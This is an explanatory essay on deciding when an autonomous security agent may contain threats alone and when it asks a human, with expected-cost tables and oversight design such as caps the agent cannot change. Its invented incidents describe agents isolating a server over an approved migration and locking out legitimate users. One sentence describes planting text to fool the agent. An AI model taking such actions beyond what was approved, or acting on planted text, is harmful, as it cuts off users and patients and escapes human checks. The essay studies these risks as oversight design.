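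Nobody has tested SecODD in a working security team. Kang and colleagues applied it to two invented incidents. In one, an agent mistakes an approved file migration for ransomware and isolates an important server. The logs, human override and rollback all pass the audit, but the action itself fails the audit because the company hadn't entered the migration in the agent's domain. In the other, clocks drift during maintenance, many logins fail, and an agent locks out legitimate users across the organization before staff hear about it.

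The migration example shows a weakness in the approach. Three of the four checks passed, but customers still lost service because the agent had no information about one planned change. A self-driving car can often detect that it has started to rain, but a defender may have information about a migration only if someone has updated a calendar. Keeping the domain accurate could take a lot of work in a company that changes its systems every day.

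### When to act and when to ask

An invented example shows how a company could decide which actions need approval. Suppose an alert has a 70% chance of being true. If it is true, there is a 20% chance that the attacker will take over the network while the agent waits for approval, and a takeover would cost $1 million. Waiting therefore costs $200,000 on average if the alert is true, or $140,000 after accounting for the chance of a false alarm.

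If an alert has a 30% chance of being false and wrongly isolating a laptop costs $1,000, the expected cost of isolating it is $300, so the agent should act at once. If wrongly isolating a hospital server costs $1 million, the expected cost at the same false-alert rate is $300,000, so the agent should ask for approval first.

In general, the agent should act without asking when p × D is greater than (1 − p) × W, where p is the probability that the alert is true, D is the loss from delay if it is true, and W is the loss from a wrong action. This means p must be above W/(W + D), which is about 0.5% for the laptop and 83% for the server.

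| Situation | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of acting wrongly | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One laptop | $140,000 | $300 | Act |
| 1,500 laptops because of one alert | $140,000 | $450,000 | Ask |
| Hospital server | $140,000 | $300,000 | Ask |
| Hospital server, 50% chance of takeover during the wait | $350,000 | $300,000 | Act |
| Hospital server, same attack but quicker approval cuts the chance to 30% | $210,000 | $300,000 | Ask |

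Permission to isolate one laptop shouldn't automatically extend to 1,500. With these numbers, the agent should ask for approval before isolating more than 466 laptops in response to a single alert. A company could enforce this with a simple cap that the agent can't change.

Faster attacks strengthen the case for letting the agent act without waiting for approval, but a company can also speed up approval, for example by paying an analyst to be on call. Even if the attacker were certain to finish during the wait, the expected cost of waiting would be $700,000, so the agent should still ask before isolating any server whose mistaken isolation would cost more than about $2.3 million.

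These calculations assume that the analyst always catches a false alarm. If analysts approved 60% of wrong isolations, asking an analyst before isolating the hospital server would save only $120,000 on average, less than the $140,000 cost of the delay. The company would then do better to improve the review than to keep it as a formality.

The agent could also isolate the server and ask right afterward. Suppose the $1 million cost of a mistake comes from ten hours offline at $100,000 an hour. If a person reviewed every isolation within an hour, a mistake would cost $100,000, or $30,000 on average, and acting at once would be cheaper than waiting for approval. This is the best argument for having people on the loop. The argument fails if the worst harm comes in the first few minutes, as it might if doctors suddenly lost access to a patient's records.

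The 0.7 probability is uncertain. If half of such alerts are 90% likely to be true and the other half 50%, the average is still 0.7 and the agent should still ask. But a quick log search that separated the two groups would let the agent act on the stronger alerts and ask only about the weaker ones. This would cut the average cost from $140,000 to $100,000, so the search would be worth up to $40,000 per alert.

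An overconfident agent is more dangerous. If it reports a probability of 0.9 when the true figure is 0.7, it will isolate the server under the rule, which costs the company $300,000 on average, compared with $140,000 for waiting. An attacker could cause the same error by planting text that makes a false alarm look convincing, so that the defender takes the hospital offline. The company should therefore estimate p from how often similar alerts have turned out to be true, not from the agent's stated confidence.

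After the invented ransomware incident, Kang and colleagues recommend requiring two independent signs of an attack before containment. If a second sign is five times as likely during a real attack as during a false alarm, it raises the probability of an attack from 0.7 to about 0.92, enough to justify isolating the server at once. But if both signs come from a log that the attacker can write to, the second barely raises the probability.
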